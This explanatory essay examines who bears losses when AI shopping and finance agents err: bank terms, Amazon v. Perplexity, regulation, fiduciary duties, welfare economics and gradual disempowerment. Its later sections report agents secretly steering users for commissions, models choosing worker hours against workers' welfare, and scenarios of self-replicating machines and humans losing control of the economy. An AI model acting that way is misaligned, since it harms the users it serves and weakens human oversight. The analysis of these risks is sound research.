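American banks have started to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. In May 2026, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated everything done by a customer's human delegate as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". From November 24, the bank may also treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that large banks are telling customers they must bear the consequences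 themselves if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

A contract can't remove rights that Regulation E gives customers, so bank terms that make customers bear losses from AI agents matter most where those rights are unclear. California is examining whether banks are shifting losses to customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

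Other banks restrict agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can share read-only data with some services. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents.

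The liability problem these banks cite for keeping agents out is real, but they also have a financial reason. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more, which customers would see as a benefit. A rule that made liability clear would remove only the first reason, so it would test whether liability explains the banks' resistance.

### What does the agent's provider owe?

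The provider is the company best placed to prevent the mistake, but it is often the hardest to claim compensation from. Its terms of service usually limit what it owes, and few users read these terms or could change them. Participants at the bankers' conference doubted that many people would sue over small losses, because legal costs are high and many online services require private arbitration and rule out class actions.

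American product liability law is also a poor fit, because courts generally don't apply it to purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover the purchase of a working lens that doesn't fit the buyer's camera.

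A British user who pays for the agent has a better claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its terms. Checking whether a lens fits the camera named in the request seems a fairly basic part of that care. A user of a free agent would first have to show that there was a contract for the service. EU rules on digital services also cover people who provide personal data instead of money, but leave compensation for losses mostly to national law.

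A good economic argument for making providers pay for clear mistakes is that it gives them a reason to prevent those mistakes. Suppose an agent buys the wrong thing once in 500 purchases, at an average loss of $300, or 60 cents per purchase. An extra compatibility check costs 10 cents per purchase and prevents half of the mistakes, so it saves 30 cents in losses. A provider that pays for mistakes will add the check. If users pay instead, the provider gains from adding it only when enough of them would otherwise notice the mistakes and leave.

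Full compensation would give users less reason to write careful instructions, and some would claim that an agent had misunderstood them when they had changed their minds. To limit these problems, a provider could keep a record of the original request and cover only the part of each loss above $50. It could also offer this compensation voluntarily, as a selling point.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A separate question is whether a shop can use the law to keep a customer's agent out. Amazon blocked outside agents from its site, then sued Perplexity in a federal court in California. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things when asked. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI and broke the site's terms. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer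 without authorisation, and a similar Californian law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have barred the assistant from Amazon during the case. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, not just the customers'. Perplexity appealed, and temporary stays kept the order from taking effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

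On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, overturned the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the ruling depended on the route the data took. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't. It said an earlier case was different because a company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

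McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent. Amazon had argued that it would suffer harm because the assistant might not choose the best price or product for the user, but the judges found its evidence weak.

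MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the court to reconsider and that it refused on September 10. The appeals court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under the two anti-hacking laws. It sent the case back to the lower court, where it continues.

Amazon might still succeed with a claim based on its terms of service or on another legal wrong. The result could also differ if the agent ran in a browser on its provider's servers, because the provider would then communicate with the shop directly. This gives developers a legal reason to run agents through the user's computer, even though the shopper and the shop may see no difference.

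The decision may also move some risk to users. If users are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its rules, and the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now pursue users. Amazon could easily close their accounts, though suing them would be bad for its business.

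The judges ruled only on access and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, so the ruling doesn't decide who pays for a bad purchase. A provider that cited "a tool, not a person" to avoid paying for the lens would be applying the phrase more broadly than the court did.

### What British regulators expect

The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could have to pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and compensate customers.

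If the shop's own chatbot had told the user's agent that the lens fits a Nikon, the shop couldn't blame the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The guidance is less clear about a personal agent that misunderstands what its user wants. Its closest example is a service whose agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching deal. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. It should also fix the agent quickly if it keeps recommending deals that don't match what customers want. These rules would cover an agent that hid a commission or repeatedly bought the wrong lenses, but one honest mistake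 might not break them. Even if the business is fined, the money doesn't go to the user.

#### The Mills review's recommendations

The FCA regulates financial activities such as giving investment advice, but a general chatbot may do something very similar without needing the FCA's permission. Mills recommends that the FCA review how people use such chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether the current boundary of regulation still makes sense. He wanted the review finished within three to six months of his July report, so by January 2027 at the latest. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it where it is.

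The Treasury can already apply FCA rules to particular activities without requiring the company to get full authorisation. An AI provider might, for example, have to follow rules on paid placement of savings accounts without becoming a regulated adviser. Mills thinks this deserves attention because referral fees and preferential ranking could become normal in chatbots before regulators react.

He recommends that agents that act should, at minimum, have a valid instruction from an identifiable customer and a mandate that others can verify and the customer can revoke. He also recommends that the FCA clarify who is accountable when something goes wrong. He prefers to build these standards into Open Finance, a planned system for sharing financial data with the customer's consent, but admits that agents may spread before it is ready.

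The FCA's board and executives decide what to do with these recommendations. They would make it easier for everyone in a dispute to establish what the customer had authorised. The FCA would still have to work out how to divide losses between the bank, the provider and the customer.

### Proposals in the EU and the US

The European Commission scheduled its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. Its consultation on the Act covered manipulative design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Those subjects relate more to steering people's choices than to honest mistakes. The proposal would have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case.

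American lawmakers discussed AI agents in early September 2026, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) lists responsibility for the agents' payments among the open problems. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association thought new federal rules were unlikely in the short term. It suggested private rules for banks, shops and AI developers, like the card network rules that already protect customers more than the law requires. Such rules could arrive quickly, but users have no vote on them, and agents might send payments through cheaper systems that don't follow them.

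Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The user still has to prove that the company did something wrong and caused the loss. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that finance lawyers expect lawsuits to test existing consumer laws, so courts may answer some questions about liability before legislators do.

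### Should an agent's provider owe a fiduciary duty?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in another person's interest. Trustees owe one to the people whose money they hold, and human agents generally owe one to the people they act for. In the US, a real estate agent who acts for a buyer and receives money from someone else normally has to disclose the payment and get the buyer's consent.

The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the standard American definition of agency describes a relationship between persons, so it is unclear whether an AI shopping agent qualifies. The practical proposal is to place the duty of loyalty on the company that provides the agent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law can judge AI by objective standards of behaviour. Under such standards, a court wouldn't need to decide whether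 the software meant to be loyal.

The main attraction is that the user could claim any commission the provider took secretly. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a company helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo and took a €10 million commission from the seller without properly disclosing it. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors. In the earlier example, a provider earned $30 by recommending a vacuum cleaner that was worth $15 less to the user. Under the same rule, the user could claim the whole $30 without proving that the other cleaner was better. If the secret steering were discovered, the provider would gain nothing from it.

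Courts may not impose this duty on their own. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers, and took commission from the lenders, owed the customers no fiduciary duty. The dealers were selling cars and pursuing their own interests. A shop's own AI assistant closely resembles these dealers. A personal agent whose provider promises that it works for the user is closer to the company in the hotel case, but providers could word their terms to avoid the comparison unless legislation stopped them.

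#### Cost

If providers owed users a fiduciary duty, they might pass on the cost of complying or stop offering free agents. People with little money might then have no agent at all, which could be worse for them than a slightly biased one. Evidence from human advisers is fairly reassuring. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, used differences between American states to study sales of annuities, a retirement product. It found that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $250 on $100,000. But annuities are large purchases, and a gain of $250 can cover a lot of compliance costs. A duty that costs $2 per purchase would not be worthwhile for toothpaste. Legislators could therefore start with agents that manage savings, insurance or home purchases.

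American robo-advisers already owe their customers the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. The law didn't prevent a conflict of interest at Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, but it gave the regulator something to enforce. In 2022, Schwab paid $187 million to settle charges that it had misled customers about the service, without admitting or denying them. The service charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, from which Schwab earned interest. According to the regulator, Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would leave customers worse off in most market conditions.

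#### Vagueness

It is unclear whether an agent required to "act in the user's interest" should move $4,000 into a betting account at midnight. If providers feared lawsuits over such decisions, they might make their agents refuse anything risky, which would be more paternalistic than users want.

This is a strong objection to a broad duty to do what is best for the user, but a weak one to a ban on secret profits, because a court can establish whether a provider took a commission without deciding how the user ought to live. Legislators could therefore impose a strict duty of loyalty, require only reasonable care in carrying out instructions, and let users choose their own goals. The user might recover the price of the lens under the duty of care, but wouldn't under the duty of loyalty, since the agent bought it by honest mistake.

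#### Divided loyalties

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal to make social media companies fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and can't also put users first when the business depends on exploiting them. Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. His reply seems right as a matter of law, but companies would still be tempted to exploit users. A provider funded by subscriptions could obey the duty fairly easily, while one funded by commissions would have to change its business.

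A provider also has many users, and two of them may want the same flat. Human agents face this problem too. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1992), an estate agent in Bermuda had acted for the owners of two neighbouring houses. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held that this was a normal part of the job. The agent had to keep each client's information confidential. An AI provider could likewise keep one buyer's price limit from another buyer's agent, and it could also refuse to let anyone pay for priority.

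Consent is a harder problem because fiduciary law usually allows a conflict of interest if the principal knows about it and agrees, and most users would agree by tapping a button. The earlier evidence on disclosure suggests such consent would protect them poorly. Legislators could instead require one of the remedies from the vacuum cleaner example, either equal commissions on competing products or commissions passed on to the user.

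## If AI made most economic decisions, would the economy still serve people?

A duty of loyalty protects one user in one purchase. If agents made most purchases, their combined choices would also influence what companies produce and charge. The standard economic argument that markets serve people well depends on people making the choices.

### The first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions produces a Pareto efficient outcome, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026) lists the main conditions in *Post-AGI Economies*: everything that matters to people has a market, nobody is big enough to move prices, nobody affects others except through prices, and everyone buys what they like best from what they can afford.

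The proof is short when the stock of goods is fixed. Anything Ana would like better than what she bought must cost more, or she would have bought it. The same goes for everyone else. Redistributing the goods to make Ana happier and nobody less happy would therefore require a set of goods that costs more, at current prices, than everything people now have. But the goods would be the same, so their total cost can't rise, and no such redistribution is possible.

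The result is about efficiency, not fairness. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient, because helping anyone else would mean taking something from the owner.

The first step of the proof can fail when people delegate their choices. Suppose Ana prefers tea, Ben prefers coffee, and a packet of either costs $5. Ana's agent buys coffee by mistake, and Ben's agent buys tea by mistake. The shop has sold one packet of each, as it would have if both agents had been right, but Ana and Ben would both gain by swapping.

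### When prices stop reflecting what people want

Hadfield and Koh distinguish this harm to individuals from the distortion of prices. Ana and Ben got the wrong packets, but prices still reflected how much tea and coffee people wanted. If both agents had bought coffee, its price would have tended to rise, and growers would have had a reason to plant more coffee and less tea, even though Ana wanted tea.

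Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together rule out this second harm. Each buyer must be small compared with the market, and the agents' errors must be independent and average zero. Suppose the agents of a million households each buy one carton of oat milk too many or one too few, at random. Total demand will typically be wrong by only about 1,000 cartons, the square root of a million. But if all the agents run on one model that buys a tenth of a carton too many on average, demand will be 100,000 cartons too high.

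AI agents' errors seem unlikely to be independent. In the simulated shop described earlier, agents running on the same model favoured the same positions on the page. Hadfield and Koh also point out that companies may use copies of one agent, which will make the same mistakes. They compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

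Shared mistakes can occasionally help buyers. Suppose everyone values a video game at $20, and its only seller charges $20. If the buyers' AI agents all wrongly value it at $15, the seller has to cut the price to $15, and every buyer gains $5. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which lower prices more than make up for the agents' errors.

Better choices by AI also don't guarantee that customers gain, because sellers respond to them. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, when a perfectly informed AI picks one product for each customer, sellers raise prices, which can leave customers as a group worse off. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated a market with two sellers and complicated prices. An AI with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for an AI that saw verified total prices. Yet once sellers had adjusted, customers did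 better with the AI that saw verified totals. That advantage is uncertain, since it could disappear or reverse when Ning recalculated it with resampled scenarios.

### Machines that make only machines

Prices could fail more drastically if AI also ran production. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Hadfield and Koh discuss this model as a stark example of the welfare theorem failing.

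The supply of electricity is fixed. Firms decide how much each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how it divides its output between new machines and consumer goods. The machine copies that software onto every machine it makes. An ideal machine makes one replacement for itself and then produces consumer goods.

Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 replacements. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for the faulty machines, so firms have no reason to give those machines enough electricity to multiply, and the fault doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get the same electricity as the others and become ten times as numerous in about 230 generations.

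Ely and Szentes prove that inspection doesn't solve the problem unless it is perfect. A smaller fault spreads more slowly, but it is also harder to detect, and the market penalty for it shrinks faster than the advantage the fault provides. Some faults are therefore always small enough to spread. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

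This depends on strong assumptions, including that doubling all inputs always doubles output. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests dropping that assumption, since rising costs would then make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. *The Selfish Machine* responds to evolutionary arguments of this kind by arguing that people use foresight to choose which AI systems to reproduce, and can choose docile ones. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

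The most important assumption seems to be that people can't rewrite the software. In the version where buyers can't tell machines apart, electricity ends up free but nobody has any consumer goods. Anyone who could program even one machine to make food would have an enormous market. AI companies retrain and replace their models all the time, so the result works better as an argument against relying on prices alone than as a forecast.

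### A welfare theorem for delegated choices

Perrier's paper asks what would make the welfare theorem true again when agents choose for people. It defines an agent's divergence as

divergence = the agent's score for an option − the principal's welfare from that option,

with both measured on the same scale. Perrier shows that the loss from the agent's choice is never more than its divergence for the option it picked minus its divergence for the best option.

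For example, the cheap ticket with the 14-hour layover had a utility of −1,110 for the traveller, but an agent that scores tickets only by price gives it −900, a divergence of 210. The $1,020 ticket without the layover has a divergence of zero. The loss from choosing the cheap ticket therefore can't exceed $210, and it was $90. An agent that overrated both tickets by $210 would do no harm, because it would still rank them correctly.

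Perrier's main result concerns an "autonomy-complete equilibrium", a competitive market in which everything that affects people's welfare, including their rights and their freedom to choose, has a price, a fixed assignment or legal protection. Perrier proves that such a market is efficient under seven conditions. One is that any divergence is corrected, so that agents make the choices their principals would have made. Another is that nobody can manipulate people's beliefs or tastes without paying for it or facing rules against it. Buyers must also be able to verify what they are buying. If AI-written certificates make fakes look genuine, fakes and genuine goods will sell at the same price and the theorem no longer applies.

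The condition on agents assumes away much of the problem, since it requires agents to make the right choices for people. The theorem is more useful as a checklist of conditions. If one fails, the market is no longer guaranteed to be efficient, though it may still work well. For agents with the wrong goals, Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of how developers trained them.

### Income that hides how people are doing

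Governments also rely on people's choices when they set taxes. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when an agent influences how much someone works, for example by choosing a delivery driver's shifts.

Suppose a driver earns $25 an hour and keeps $15 after a 40% tax. If they choose their own hours, they stop working when another hour of rest and free time is worth $15 to them. If a slightly higher tax makes them drop the last hour, they lose about $15 of pay and gain rest and free time worth about the same. The change in hours therefore hardly affects their welfare, although they also pay more tax on the hours they still work.

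This no longer holds if an agent chooses the hours. An agent that favours the delivery platform might keep the driver working until the last hour costs them $17.50, so dropping that hour would leave them $2.50 better off. An over-cautious agent might stop when the last hour costs only $12.50, and dropping that hour would leave the driver $2.50 worse off. The tax office could see the same income and the same reaction to the tax in both cases.

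Zhang and colleagues call income "welfare-opaque" when two economies can look identical to the government even though the same change in people's earnings affects their true welfare differently. They prove that such pairs of economies exist and derive a correction to the standard formula for the best tax rate. If everything else in the formula stays fixed, it can be rearranged as

best marginal rate = t − (1 − t) × w,

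where t is the best rate with faithful agents and w is what the worker gains, in dollars, from earning one more dollar. For the overworked driver, w is −$2.50 ÷ $25, or −0.1. If t is 40%, the best rate rises to 46%, and for the underworked driver it falls to 34%. (This counts a dollar for the driver as equal to a dollar of tax revenue.) A government that knew only that w was between −0.1 and 0.1 could narrow the rate to that range.

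Zhang and colleagues note that changing the agent's goals, or letting workers override it, would deal with the problem more directly than a tax.

They also had five AI models choose weekly hours for invented workers, in 4,500 runs. Each option came with a score for how good it was for the worker. The models always chose the highest-scoring option when told to do so as the worker's assistant. When the instructions also favoured completed work, Claude mostly still chose the best option for the worker, GLM mostly chose fewer hours than that, and GPT-mini mostly chose more. Qwen often chose fewer and often chose more. GPT-mini and Qwen added hours mainly for the lowest-paid workers. The experiment involved no real workers, but the results suggest that a government couldn't apply the same correction to every agent.

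### Could people gradually lose their influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need citizens who work and pay taxes, so both have reasons to take people's interests into account. Those reasons weaken as AI replaces human labour and makes more of the decisions.

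If a company that lets AI handle its purchasing and investment outperforms one that waits for human approval, its competitors will copy it or shrink. As people earn less, they have less influence over what the economy produces, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. AI may also produce much of the culture that shapes what people ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another until people couldn't reverse them, even if each AI did what its designer intended.

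*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams made up of people and AI assistants. Competition will favour the teams if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

#### Ownership and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people can lose their wages without losing their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can create more systems until those wages fall, and governments can tax what remains. Well-aligned agents could invest the owners' money for them.

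This is a good answer to the claim that people as a whole must lose control, but it does little for those who own nothing. Suppose workers in an economy receive $60 and owners receive $40, and AI then doubles output and replaces every worker. The owners would receive all $200, and a worker without savings would receive nothing unless the government taxed the owners. The poorer half of American households own only a few percent of household wealth, so many people's influence would depend more on votes than on property.

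The reply accepts that governments may care less about citizens whose work they don't need, and predicts that economic power will become much more concentrated. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The reply also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, though this helps only if people act while their votes still matter.

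#### Agents for everyone

A loyal agent for everyone might help people defend their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by one of the original paper's authors, argues that this would help but probably wouldn't be enough. Companies and governments would have agents too, and could spend more on them. Today, someone who sues a large company can sometimes outwit its lawyers, because both sides rely on human brains. A cheap personal agent would have less chance against a much more powerful corporate one. A company's agents could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal agents would have different goals.

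Project Deal, where weaker agents got worse prices, supports part of this concern. But it tested bargaining between individuals, so it provides little evidence about lawsuits or politics. The post concludes that people would also need a state committed to preserving their influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, but not people noticing the problem, organising and changing course. Some banks and shops already resist delegation by blocking AI agents, and some people don't want an agent to act alone. But this resistance could weaken if people who refuse to delegate keep paying more than those who do.

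Delegating shopping to AI agents reduces people's influence over production only to the extent that the agents are unfaithful. A person who spends $30,000 a year through a faithful agent has as much influence as one who spends it in person. If the agent is unfaithful, some of that influence passes to whoever shaped its choices. More faithful agents can solve this problem, but they can't give spending power to someone who has no income.

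### Losing the skill to check an agent

People who delegate a task get less practice at it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Some ways of using the AI, such as asking it to explain its code, were associated with higher scores.

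Household finances may work differently from programming, but couples are a useful comparison because one partner often handles the money. In *On a Need-to-Know Basis* (2019), Adrian Ward and John Lynch found that in longer relationships, the partner in charge of the money tended to know more about finance, but the other partner didn't. They suggest that people fail to learn about things someone else takes care of.

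People can fill gaps in their knowledge when they expect to need it. Joanne Hsu found in *Aging and Strategic Learning* (2016) that older married women in the United States learned more about finance as widowhood approached. People who rely on an AI agent may get no such warning before its provider closes, raises its price or makes a serious mistake.

Loss of skill also makes approval a weaker safeguard, much as too many prompts do. A user who no longer understands pensions may read every word of a proposed transfer and still miss what is wrong with it.

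Many people have little financial knowledge to lose, and an agent could teach them some. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a good class. A financial agent could ask its user to predict which of two mortgages is cheaper before showing the answer. But this would take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

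It is harder to say how these effects balance out over several years. Even for finance professionals, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) lists as an open question whether AI helps or hinders beginners in developing independent judgement. It recommends following people over time and testing them without AI. Researchers could test households the same way, for example by asking people to compare two loans unaided before they get an agent and again three years later.

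### Tastes and the value of choosing

An agent can also change what its user wants. Suppose someone likes two brands of coffee almost equally, and their agent always buys the one they slightly prefer. After a year they are used to that brand and have forgotten how the other tastes. The purchase record now suggests a strong preference, which the agent helped create.

Recommendations can influence how much people value a product. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people songs with star ratings that supposedly predicted how much they would like each one. The ratings were random, but people offered to pay more for higher-rated songs. They could listen to the songs first, so they weren't just guessing about quality. The experiment measured an immediate effect, so it is weaker evidence that an agent would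 permanently change someone's tastes.

Changing tastes make it harder to judge whether an economy serves people. If people come to like whatever AI agents buy for them, high satisfaction may show only that they have adapted. Perrier argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced isn't as good for a person as satisfying one they formed themselves. That distinction is difficult to apply, since parents, friends and advertisers have always influenced what people like, and a friend who introduces someone to jazz does them no harm. Influence is more worrying when a provider profits from it and the user doesn't know about it.

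Perrier also holds that free choice is valuable in itself. Some experiments show that people will pay for it. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The average participant would give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Someone who felt the same about an AI agent, and could get $100 of value by choosing for themselves, would delegate only if the agent could get them about $109 to $118. The result may not apply to AI agents, though, because software isn't a human partner and people may enjoy answering quiz questions more than comparing energy tariffs.

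Choosing for oneself surely matters more for some decisions than for others. Few people would miss renewing their home insurance, but a birthday present means less if the giver's agent picked it and the giver never saw it. People can keep the choices they care about and delegate the rest, as long as shopping without an agent remains practical. If shops replaced price tags with bargaining between agents, anyone who wanted to buy groceries without an agent might have to haggle with software over every item.
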